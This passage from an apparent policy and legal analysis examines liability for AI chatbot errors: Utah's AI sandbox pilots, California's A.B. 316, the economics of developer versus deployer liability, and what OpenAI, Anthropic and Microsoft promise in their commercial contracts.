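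A knowledge requirement gives a company a reason to avoid finding out what its chatbot gets wrong. The defence at least reverses that incentive, because the company can use testing in its favour.

### Supervised pilots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) also lets companies that use AI apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes a particular state rule for up to 12 months. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms with the agency responsible for the rule. Each agreement must limit how the company uses the AI, list its safeguards and require it to report to the office. Amendments in 2026 require the office to carry out regular audits and let it grant up to two 12-month extensions.

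In December 2024, Utah made an early agreement with ElizaChat, an app for teenagers' mental wellness. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records that the company received 30 days to correct the problem if the app strayed into conversations that legally require a licensed therapist. In exchange, the company had to set up a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. Utah therefore assumed the model would make mistakes and focused on how the company would respond.

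Later pilots have involved prescriptions. In one, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, which physicians have challenged. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending the suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

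The AI office now lists two changes to Doctronic's contract. Under the original terms, the AI could qualify for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications must now reach 250 separately. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of approved drugs. It doesn't attribute either change to the board's letter. Both changes narrow what the AI may do without requiring any change to the model.

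### Nolla Health's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's service treats acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month.

The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot order isotretinoin (sold as Accutane), hormonal treatments taken by mouth, or any controlled substance. The system must also block or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The AI office calls these "hard stops" and wants ordinary fixed rules to enforce them. Such rules apply whatever the model proposes, like the ordering system that rejected the British shop's 80% coupon.

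Physicians then review the prescriptions in three stages:

1. Two independent Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact once the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stop across hundreds of cases.
3. In the long term, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% of cases, along with every adverse event or clinical disagreement.

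After a critical system failure or severe adverse event, the service returns to full physician review, and the company must report the incident to the state within 24 hours.

This is much closer to a behavioural standard than anything in section 13-77-102. It sets a number the system must reach and a reward for reaching it. The reward is probably large, because paying two physicians to work on every prescription must be expensive for a service that starts at $4.99 a month, so Nolla has a good reason to make its AI more accurate.

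It can do so at any layer, however. A better model would raise the agreement rate, but so would clearer instructions or a policy of sending more of the difficult patients to a human. The office counts these referrals as the tool working correctly. The rate also depends on the reviewers. Reed and colleagues worry that people come to approve whatever an AI proposes, and a tired physician who accepted every suggestion would produce perfect agreement. Requiring two independent reviewers reduces that risk, and outside auditors are supposed to test the safeguards.

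The pilot leaves Nolla legally responsible for its AI. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also requires malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or proof that the company can insure itself. flyingpenguin had objected that companies can use their terms of service to escape liability, and Utah has prevented this for this one product.

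Two state agencies made the agreement with Nolla's parent company and its subsidiary. If Nolla rents its model, the model's developer has made no promises to Utah. Any improvement Nolla makes through its drug list, hard stops or physicians will apply only to Nolla's service.

### California's version reaches developers

California adopted a broader rule in October 2025. A.B. 316, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI they "developed, modified, or used" caused the alleged harm autonomously. Unlike Utah's rule, it applies to private lawsuits, including negligence claims like Moffatt's, and to AI that doesn't hold conversations. It also names developers directly.

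The legislature was again ruling out an argument that had not succeeded. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no examples of defendants winning with that argument. The only attempt it cited was *Moffatt*, and it repeated the error of attributing the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. Baker Botts, a US law firm, writes that some AI developers have tried this defence, but the committee's example involved a deployer.

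The committee nevertheless expected the bill to affect behaviour. It reasoned that companies will invest in safety if they face liability for careless design or testing, and that immunity would remove that incentive. This is a reasonable account of negligence law, but the committee acknowledged that it described "the state of the law currently", so the bill preserved an existing incentive more than it created one.

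Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final statute addresses this objection by letting defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of others (their share of the blame). Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the statute does not create strict liability.

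The provision on comparative fault matters most for developers. Suppose a Californian passenger sues both an airline and the developer of its bot over a fare rule the bot invented. The companies can still blame each other, though neither can blame the bot alone. If the passenger has valid claims against both, a court may have to examine what each company did. But A.B. 316 doesn't make those claims valid, and the developer could still argue that it owed the passenger no duty or couldn't have foreseen the use.

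### Whose intention counts

Neither state's rule covers how to prove intent when nobody at the company intended what the AI did. Gervais and Nay address this problem in their Stanford white paper, arguing that courts have never needed direct access to anyone's mind, because they infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it was a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. They extend the point to contracts that software makes without human review, arguing that a company's decision to deploy the software supplies the intent a contract requires.

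Applied to Utah, this reasoning might let the division treat an airline's decision to have a bot quote fares as enough to make any false quotes intentional. That seems harder to argue than the point about contracts. Contract law goes by outward conduct to protect the person who relied on it, whereas a requirement that a seller acted "knowingly" usually separates cheating from honest mistakes. Gervais and Nay recognise that intent plays a different role in different areas of law, so their approach does not guarantee that the division would win.

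They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional, which Lee and colleagues summarise. A court would consider:

- how far the AI went beyond its instructions;
- how persistently it pursued a goal;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour;
- where the company deployed it, including whether its users were vulnerable.

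An airline's support bot would score high on reliance, because the airline presents it as an official source, but probably low on persistence. Some of these factors depend partly on how the developer trained the model, so applying the framework could draw attention to developers as well as deployers. No court has to use the framework, which Lee and colleagues caution is not an established legal test.

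Their practical advice is about what a company should be able to prove after something goes wrong. They recommend limits on the AI's authority, approval steps, logs, testing records and evidence of how the company had configured the system at the time. A deployer can do all this without changing the model's weights. Some of these measures, particularly the approval steps, would prevent harm, while others would mainly help the company defend itself.

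### Federal law

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. A federal statute that displaced only the states' AI-specific rules would remove section 13-77-102 and A.B. 316 but leave in place the general consumer and negligence laws that make companies responsible for misleading customers. Those two rules mostly confirm what the general laws already implied, so losing them would change little for the airline.

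Utah's pilots are more exposed, because a company such as Nolla depends on the state's permission to operate as it does. The AI office acknowledges that its agreements adjust only Utah's professional rules and don't affect the US Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical products, software and devices. If the FDA required its own approval for prescribing software, a company with a Utah agreement would still need to obtain it.

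## When a deployer's liability should reach the developer: the economics

When an airline's support bot invents a fare rule, the law could make the airline, the developer, or both pay for the passenger's loss. Economists compare such rules mainly by how much each one leads firms to spend on preventing harm. They developed the basic theory for cases like car crashes and faulty water heaters, but it fits chatbots fairly well. The theory implies that if the two firms can bargain freely and can judge what they are buying, it should not matter which is liable. The economic case for making developers liable depends on how far real firms fall short of those conditions.

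### How much care is worth taking

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, imagines an accident that causes a loss of 100. Without any care, its probability is 15%, so the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size) is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because moving from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces the expected loss by only 2. In general, if a firm spends x on care and p(x) is the resulting probability of a harm h, the best x minimises x + p(x)h.

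A firm that is never liable pays only for the care it takes, so it spends nothing on care. Under strict liability it also pays for the accidents it causes, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Negligence gives the same result if the court sets the standard of care at exactly the right level, because meeting the standard costs the firm less than falling short and paying for accidents.

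In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) points out that a negligence standard cannot include precautions the court is unable to observe, so firms have too little reason to take them. Careful training of a model may be one such precaution. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for the harm even if the court cannot observe the precautions it failed to take.

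Shavell also considers accidents that both parties can help prevent. Victims who are always fully compensated have no financial reason to be careful, so the law usually reduces or refuses compensation to careless victims. The same applies to a developer and an airline. If the developer reimbursed every loss, the airline could leave last year's fare rules in its bot's documents at no cost to itself. Making the developer pay only when the airline has been reasonably careful gives both firms a reason to be careful. But a court would need to know what counts as reasonable care by an airline, and *Moffatt* gave almost no guidance on that.

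### A model shared by 1,000 deployers

Suppose 1,000 businesses rent the same model for their support bots, and each expects to lose $20,000 a year to claims over false answers. A deployer can buy an output filter for $3,000 a year, which halves its losses. Alternatively, the developer can spend $5 million a year on retraining, which cuts every deployer's losses by 80%. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentives.

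| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| A filter at every deployer | $3 million | $10 million | $13 million |
| Retraining | $5 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| Both | $8 million | $2 million | $10 million |

Retraining alone is cheapest. Adding filters to the retrained model would cost another $3 million and save only $2 million, assuming they still caught half the errors.

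The result depends on how many firms share the model, because retraining costs the same however many benefit. With 300 deployers, the total would be $3.9 million with filters and $6.2 million with retraining. Retraining becomes cheaper only once there are 556 deployers. Below that number, a filter can be the right response to liability even if it looks like a way to avoid retraining.

Suppose there are 1,000 deployers and the law makes only them liable. A deployer with a filter spends $3,000 a year on it and loses another $10,000, for a total of $13,000. With the retrained model it would lose only $4,000, so it would pay up to $9,000 extra for that model. Together the deployers would pay up to $9 million for work that costs $5 million, so a deal could leave the deployers and the developer $4 million better off in total.

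If the law makes the developer liable instead, the developer will retrain the model to reduce its payouts and pass the cost on to deployers. If competition keeps the developer's price close to its costs, each deployer pays $9,000 a year under either rule. Of this, $5,000 covers retraining and $4,000 covers the remaining losses, which the deployer pays directly if it is liable and through a higher price if the developer is.

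*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users may injure other people. An airline running a rented chatbot is in a similar position to the lawnmower's owner. The paper proves that holding only the user liable gives the best possible result if users can pay for the harm they cause. Users then take proper care and demand safe products, which manufacturers compete to supply. But the proof assumes that the market is perfectly competitive and that buyers can see exactly how safe each product is.

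### Improvements that a buyer cannot verify

Buyers of language models often can't tell whether the developer has retrained the model. Suppose the developer offers the retrained model for an extra $7,000 a year. It keeps $2 million if it pays for the retraining, but $7 million if it takes the money and changes nothing. A deployer that can't tell the difference will refuse to pay extra and will buy the filter instead, so the total cost is $13 million rather than $9 million. Shavell reaches the same conclusion about consumer products. If buyers know only the average risk across firms, a firm that is not liable takes no care, because it couldn't charge more for doing so.

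This problem is more serious for rare errors than for frequent ones. An airline whose bot makes dozens of small mistakes a month will notice if they stop, but it can learn very little from its own records about a mistake that might cost $2 million once in a century.

The developer could make its claim credible by promising to reimburse losses. If it had retrained the model, the promise would cost it about $4,000 a year for each deployer, compared with $20,000 if it had not. An independent tester or an insurer could also measure the improvement, if deployers trusted the results. If none of these options is available, there is a good argument for making the developer liable. It would then avoid $16 million in payouts by spending $5 million, and no deployer would have to verify the claim.

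Giving the developer a small share of the liability might not be enough to make it retrain the model. With no filters in place, retraining pays for itself once the developer bears about 31% of the losses. If the deployers have already installed filters, retraining saves only $8 million, and the developer must bear about 63% of the losses for retraining to pay for itself. Filters can therefore weaken the developer's incentive to retrain, even when the law holds both the developer and the deployers responsible.

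Rewarding only what buyers or courts can measure may also make matters worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their effort between several tasks. They give the example of paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected to shift effort away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They also discuss home remodelling contracts, which rarely penalise delay, although delays are common and unpleasant, because a builder who hurries may neglect aspects of the work that the owner can't easily measure. Commercial construction contracts often do penalise delay, which they attribute to more standardised work whose quality is easier to specify and monitor.

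A developer could face a choice between fixing the answers that customers complained about and making the model more accurate in general. If deployers or courts reward only the first, the developer will tend to shift effort there. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one task is impossible to measure, a flat payment can be better than a bonus for the task that can be measured.

This result depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. First, the tasks must compete for effort. If the tests a developer writes to fix one complaint also expose related errors, rewarding the fix would improve general accuracy too. Second, the worker must do a reasonable job without a bonus. Developers have other reasons to improve accuracy, including their reputations, but it is hard to say how strongly those reasons motivate them to get an airline's fare rules right.

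### Free-riding and bargaining power

Retraining a shared model helps every deployer, including those that didn't pay for it. If retraining costs $5 million and saves a deployer $9,000, no deployer would fund it alone, and each has reason to wait for the others to pay. A developer can partly solve this by selling the retrained model as a separate, more expensive version, as long as buyers can verify that it is better.

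Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a developer can still spend too little on safety when everyone knows how safe its model is. In this theoretical study, one developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and only the deployers pay for accidents. The developer spends money on safety before it negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Because that money is already spent, the developer has to share the benefit with the deployers. The deployers would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but separate negotiations do not produce that payment.

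In the invented example, suppose each negotiation splits the $9,000 benefit equally. The developer receives $4.5 million for work that costs $5 million, so it doesn't retrain, even though retraining would save $4 million overall. It would retrain if it kept 60% of the benefit or had 1,200 deployers instead of 1,000. In Tsoy's results, the developer's investment also rises with its bargaining power and with the number of firms it supplies. With enough deployers, it may invest so much that the deployers stop spending on safety themselves.

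Market power has mixed effects. A dominant developer can capture more of the value of a safer model, which gives it more reason to make one. But a deployer locked in to a developer may have to accept terms that make it bear every loss. Hay and Spier acknowledge that their results might change under imperfect competition, but they do not resolve the question.

In Tsoy's paper, deployers respond to liability by training the model further on their own data, not by adding filters. As with filters, each firm's spending protects only that firm. Competition pushes firms to spend more on this training than would maximise the industry's total profit. Many separate fixes are therefore not good evidence that the industry is spending its safety budget well.

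Pressure on deployers alone could reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a developer and a deployer who share revenue and each add to a product's safety. In one example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, but only 0.49 when a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49. The developer cuts its own effort because it knows the deployer must make up the difference. A negligence standard applied only to deployers could have a similar effect, since it also sets a minimum.

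Suitable minimum standards for both firms avoid this and can leave both better off. Each firm would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect, and attributes it to the earlier paper's simplified cost assumptions and failure to model competition between deployers directly. Neither study tests its predictions on data from real firms, so the idea that liability for deployers makes developers less careful remains speculative.

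### Harms nobody claims and firms that cannot pay

We have assumed so far that deployers pay for all the harm their bots cause. In practice, as Shavell notes, a victim sues only when the expected award exceeds the cost of suing. Many people misled about a $40 fee will therefore just pay it.

Suppose the 1,000 bots still cause $20 million of harm, but customers claim only a quarter of it. Each deployer now expects to pay $5,000. A filter would cost $3,000 and save the deployer only $2,500, so it doesn't buy one. Retraining would save the deployers $4 million in total, which is less than it costs. Nobody takes any precautions, and customers bear the unclaimed $15 million a year.

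Moving liability to the developer doesn't help here if customers still don't file claims, because the developer would face the same $5 million in claims and make the same decision. Fines from a regulator, or lawsuits that combine many small claims, would address the problem more directly. Developer liability helps when victims have good claims but cannot reach the deployer, perhaps because it is abroad or has closed down.

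Extending liability to the developer also helps when the deployer cannot pay the full judgment. Suppose each deployer's expected loss of $20,000 comes from a 1% chance of a $2 million judgment. A small travel agency with $100,000 in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $1,000. It therefore would not pay $3,000 for a filter, or more than $800 for the retrained model.

Hay and Spier propose that in such cases the user should pay as much as it can and the manufacturer should cover the rest. If all 1,000 deployers were this small, the developer would expect to pay $19 million a year, and retraining would save it $15.2 million. The agencies themselves would still take too little care, but the model would improve, and its price would include the harm that they could not pay for.

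This rule works less well when some users are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. 99% of buyers cause no harm with it, but the other 1% each cause $300 of harm. The average liability of $3 per unit raises the price to $13. If the harmless buyers value the product at $12.99, they all stop buying it, and only the dangerous ones remain. A developer could likewise drive away a library whose bot gives opening hours if it charged the library the same liability premium as a deployer whose bot gives debt advice. It could avoid this if it knew how each customer used its model and set the premium accordingly.

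Hay and Spier also leave open how far up the supply chain liability should extend, asking whether ammunition makers, as well as gun makers, should be liable for shootings. For AI, the equivalent question is whether liability should reach the developer's cloud and data suppliers. The theory supports including them only if they can reduce the harm cheaply and the firms closer to the customer can't pay them to do it.

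### Predictions

If this account is right, several things should be visible in how firms respond to liability:

1. Firms that train their own models should retrain them after legal claims more often than firms that rent models can get their suppliers to.
2. Firms that rent should mostly add filters, rewrite prompts or narrow what their bots do. These fixes should often fail on questions close to the one that caused the complaint.
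3. Developers should make enforceable promises first about behaviour that is cheap to measure, and offer the best terms to customers with the most bargaining power.
4. Where deployers trust a test of accuracy, they should pay more for models that do well on it. Improvement should be greatest on whatever the test measures.
5. Errors too small to sue over should persist until a regulator, a combined lawsuit or bad publicity makes them expensive.
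6. Where victims gain the right to sue developers, training-level changes should become more common, especially if the deployers are small.

Models also improve for reasons unrelated to liability, so a fair test would compare how much behaviour improved in areas where firms faced claims with how much it improved where they did not.

Early incidents give the first two predictions mixed support. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a Chevrolet dealership whose ChatGPT-powered bot agreed in December 2023 to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The bot soon went offline and received new safeguards, which fits the second prediction. In 2021, Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous stunt with an electrical outlet to a child, and Amazon then blocked similar responses and promised stronger content filters. Because Amazon controlled the whole product, its choice of a filter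 counts somewhat against the first prediction, although it was responding to public outrage rather than to a court.

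## What developers promise the firms that deploy their models

In their published contracts for business customers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic agrees to pay for losses caused by a model's false answers, so the deployer bears those losses. Both companies do promise to cover claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. OpenAI's contract also requires the deployer to pay for some claims against OpenAI.

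### What the standard terms cover

OpenAI replaced its May 2025 Services Agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026 but kept the main terms. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, records that the newer version keeps the limit on liability and the intellectual property indemnity (an indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from a specified kind of claim). ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms in July 2026 as still refusing to guarantee accuracy. The table compares the May 2025 text with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

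| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks whether answers are accurate? | The customer | The customer, which must also warn its users to check facts |
| What does the developer warrant? | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | Only that it may sign the contract and breaks none of its own corporate rules by doing so |
| Which outside claims does the developer pay for? | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
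| Which outside claims does the customer pay for? | Those related to its application, its inputs or outputs, or its breach of the contract | Those related to its inputs and data, or to certain kinds of misuse |
| What is the limit on other liability? | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI's warranty is the closest thing in either contract to a promise about how a model behaves. If the documentation said a model could return answers in a particular format and the model could not, the airline might have a claim. A claim over a false answer about fares would be harder, because OpenAI separately refuses to guarantee accurate outputs. But the warranty takes precedence over that refusal, so an error rate published in the documentation might become an enforceable promise. This gives OpenAI a reason not to publish error rates there.

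Even if the airline can prove a breach, both contracts limit what it can recover. Suppose it pays $60,000 a year for the model, and its bot misquotes a fee to 5,000 passengers, costing the airline $100 each. It would lose $500,000 but could recover at most $60,000 under either contract, unless its supplier were OpenAI and it could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Both contracts also generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. An arbitrator would probably decide whether refunds to passengers counted as direct losses, since both developers send most disputes to private arbitration. Both also bar class actions, so deployers with the same complaint could not sue together.

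The passengers might instead sue OpenAI. The airline would then have to defend OpenAI and pay any judgment, because the claim would relate to the airline's application and its outputs. The 12-month limit does not apply to indemnities, so the airline could owe far more than it paid OpenAI in fees. A law that let passengers sue developers might leave the airline paying anyway. If the deployer were a small travel agency that could not afford the judgment, OpenAI would have to pay the rest.

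Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to inputs, including passengers' questions and the documents the airline supplies, but does not mention outputs. If a passenger brings a claim over a false answer, Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to an outdated fare document, while the airline would reply that it concerns the output.

Anthropic's customers must tell their users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. An airline that uses Anthropic's model in a website chatbot must therefore tell passengers to check the bot's answers. That warning may not protect the airline from liability, just as a link to the correct rule did not protect Air Canada when its chatbot gave a wrong answer.

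OpenAI also sells products for fields in which mistakes are especially harmful, and attaches more warnings to them. According to OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, users of its healthcare product should always verify its output. Users of its financial product remain responsible for their decisions, and users of its agents are responsible for what those agents do. OpenAI offers no indemnity for services it labels as beta.

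Other developers' terms are similar. In April 2026 Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents might owe their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four make users bear the risk of relying on outputs, and the terms for paying subscribers were not materially different. Loyal Agents points out that a company building an agent on one of these models can still accept duties to its own customers. The airline could guarantee its bot's answers, but it would have to bear the cost.

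### Terms that predate *Moffatt*

The developers did not write these terms in response to rulings about chatbots. By August 2023, six months before Air Canada lost the Moffatt case, OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already made customers solely responsible for checking the accuracy of outputs. Earlier terms from Anthropic also left customers to judge whether outputs were suitable.

OpenAI has since increased deployers' exposure. An earlier version of its *Business Terms* required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their inputs, and by May 2025 the indemnity also covered outputs. This made little difference to an airline with its own bot, because the older indemnity already covered claims related to a customer's application. It matters more to a company whose employees use ChatGPT directly and pass on what it writes. There is no evidence that *Moffatt* prompted the change.

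Ordinary commercial practice is a simpler explanation for most of these terms. ConductAtlas counts comparable disclaimers on 292 of the 352 platforms it follows. The category is broad and includes Netflix's terms, which don't promise good picture quality, but how common these disclaimers are suggests that OpenAI's lawyers started from a standard software contract.

### How AI contracts compare with other software

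Figures from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts, suggest that AI developers' contracts contain fewer promises than those of other software companies, so the developers do not seem to be merely copying the rest of the industry. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack), published by Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for other software that customers rent online. The comparison figure for intellectual property comes from *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (Mack, 2025).

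| Term | AI contracts | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies customers for intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Claims rights over customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

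Mack describes the sample only as "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors", and doesn't say how many there were or who chose them. If there were 100, chance could move the 88% figure by about six points up or down, so the gap between 88% and 81% may be due to chance. The 25-point gap in documentation warranties is too large for chance to explain in a sample of that size, though it could still reflect an unusual selection of vendors. The 88% figure also includes caps of any size. Mack writes that the caps often fall below industry norms but gives no amounts, so the figure doesn't show that most vendors limit their liability to, say, one month's fees.

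Software vendors normally cap their liability, but AI vendors are unusual in how rarely they promise that their product will work as documented. OpenAI is more generous than most because it offers both that warranty and an intellectual property indemnity. Anthropic does not offer the warranty, but it provides the indemnity and promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services. That promise covers only Anthropic's own conduct, so it would not make Anthropic responsible if an airline using its model broke consumer law.

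The two developers also differ from most of the sample in how they treat customer data. OpenAI does not use a business customer's inputs or outputs to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, and Anthropic may not train models on them. Businesses want this protection for confidential material, but it also means that the airline's record of wrong answers, which would help train a better model, stays out of training by default. Both developers may use mistakes reported as feedback, but someone at the airline has to report them.

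### Microsoft's copyright guarantee

Microsoft offers a much more detailed bargain to firms that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, it defends customers against certain intellectual property claims over the output. Customers who can configure their own safety settings must take precautions in return. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists them:

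- The customer's system prompt must direct the model to prevent copyright infringement.
- The customer must test its product for reproduced third-party content, deal with any significant ongoing reproduction, and keep a report to give Microsoft if there is a claim.
- For open-ended text generation, the customer must turn on a filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions.

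For computer code, the filter may label protected material instead of blocking it, as long as the customer complies with the licence cited in the label. Microsoft can add requirements, usually with six months' notice, and a customer that makes a claim must prove that it met every requirement. These conditions do not apply to products whose safety systems customers cannot change, such as Microsoft's Copilots.

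Microsoft therefore pays only if the customer has been careful. Shavell's analysis supports this kind of arrangement when both parties can prevent an accident. The customer can also read in advance what counts as careful, unlike a firm trying to learn it from *Moffatt*.

None of the required precautions changes the model's weights. A customer qualifies for cover with a prompt, some filters and a test report. The testing requirement does more than a filter alone, since the customer must look for reproduced material that nobody has complained about. Many firms also use the filters, because every customer with an open-ended writing tool must switch them on to be covered. Microsoft has some reason to want models that reproduce less, because it has agreed to pay for what gets past the filters, but its conditions are not evidence that it has obtained such models.

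Under OpenAI's service terms, its own indemnity for outputs also lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Read literally, this means the airline could lose its protection if a passenger ignored a citation. The indemnity also doesn't cover output that the customer has modified or used with other companies' products, which could exclude many support bots. Anthropic sets no condition about filters and excludes claims only to the extent that they arise from a modification or combination.

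Developers can more easily guarantee that a model's outputs don't infringe copyright than that they are accurate. A developer can compare an output with existing works, but it would need an airline's current fare rules to tell whether an answer about fees was false. The developer also chose its training data, so it has more control over whether a model reproduces someone's book than over whether an airline keeps its documents up to date. This fits the prediction that developers will first make promises about behaviour that is easy to measure.

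Customer demand may be just as important. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a negotiating guide from a contract-review software vendor, notes that several major developers face lawsuits over copyrighted training data and that sophisticated buyers now ask for protection. Microsoft's earliest conditions cannot have been a response to *Moffatt*, because they took effect in November and December 2023, before the case was decided.

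A developer could offer a similar bargain for accuracy. It could agree to pay for false statements about fares if the airline based its bot's answers on current rules, tested the bot every month and kept a specified checking tool switched on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this in its standard terms.

### Can a vendor guarantee accuracy?

Vendors say they can't warrant a language model as they would ordinary software. According to Mack, they may argue that rigid warranties are difficult to enforce because models are probabilistic and constantly changing. The same question can produce a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, even if nobody has made a mistake.

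This is a good reason not to guarantee every answer, but a weaker reason not to guarantee an error rate, because a large enough test can show whether a bot meets the promised rate. Suppose a contract promises that a bot will answer 97% of fare questions correctly. On a test of 100 questions, a bot that is exactly 97% accurate will make five or more mistakes nearly one time in five, so five mistakes are weak evidence of a broken promise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the same bot will make about 30 mistakes on average, and the chance of 50 or more is below one in a thousand.

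ThoughtRiver recommends a compromise of this kind. The supplier warrants that its system will perform substantially in line with documented benchmarks, measured over a statistically significant sample. If performance falls well below them, the customer can ask for a fix. If the supplier doesn't provide one within 30 days, the customer can cancel that part of the service and get a refund.

The details could still make the promise weak. ThoughtRiver suggests a shortfall of more than 10% as an example of a breach. If that means 10% of the accuracy score, a bot promised at 97% could fall to 87.3% without a breach, even though its error rate would have more than quadrupled. A refund also returns the airline's fees but doesn't cover what it owes passengers.

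Vendors argue more convincingly that a bot's accuracy depends partly on the customer. A developer cannot easily promise 97% accuracy on fare questions if the airline might give the bot last year's rules. It could instead promise a score on a fixed test with known documents, but it would have reason to train for that test, and the score might be a poor guide to how well the bot answers passengers' questions. The developer could also limit the warranty to a particular version of the model, so that later updates did not affect it.

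Mack suggests remedies for a breach, including service credits, cancellation and retraining the model. Only retraining would directly require a change to the model, but refunding one airline would nearly always be cheaper. Mack also suggests that vendors could back their promises with insurance.

ThoughtRiver's guide proposes a fault standard for liability over false statements. The supplier would pay direct losses, up to the contract's cap, if an answer was materially inaccurate because the supplier had failed to use the agreed quality controls or human oversight. It would pay nothing if the customer had skipped its own checks. ThoughtRiver also suggests that buyers ask for notice within 24 hours when a supplier learns of a materially inaccurate output that someone may rely on, followed by an explanation of the cause and a free correction. ThoughtRiver expects suppliers to resist and concedes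 that they "are not going to take liability for output yet."

ThoughtRiver advises buyers to cite *Moffatt* to strengthen their case. This is one of the few direct signs that the ruling has entered negotiations between deployers and suppliers. But ThoughtRiver overstates the ruling by claiming the tribunal held that businesses cannot disclaim liability for what their AI tells customers. Air Canada does not appear to have relied on a website disclaimer. A supplier could also cite *Moffatt* against the buyer, since the tribunal placed the duty of care on the airline.

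Vendors can also share the risk by charging for results. A vendor might charge the airline $1 for each question the bot resolves and nothing when it fails, which would give the vendor a financial reason to make the bot more useful. But if the bot wrongly tells a passenger that she can change her ticket for free, she may leave satisfied, and the vendor will record a success. The airline pays $1 and later faces a dispute over a $200 fee. Results-based pricing discourages false answers only if the contract defines success as a correct answer and someone checks the answers.

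### What large customers can negotiate

Large customers can negotiate changes to the standard terms. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, an order form overrides the general terms, so a big airline could negotiate a promise about accuracy that is not in the public contract. Mack writes that large companies may require customised terms on liability and compliance, while mid-sized buyers often accept the standard ones.

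These agreements are hard to study. OpenAI's terms forbid either side from making public statements about the agreement without written permission. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports on a three-year deal in which ServiceNow, a large business software company, will build OpenAI's models into its products. The Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment, but the companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders would not know if ServiceNow had obtained a guarantee about accuracy. The most powerful buyers probably receive more than public contracts offer.

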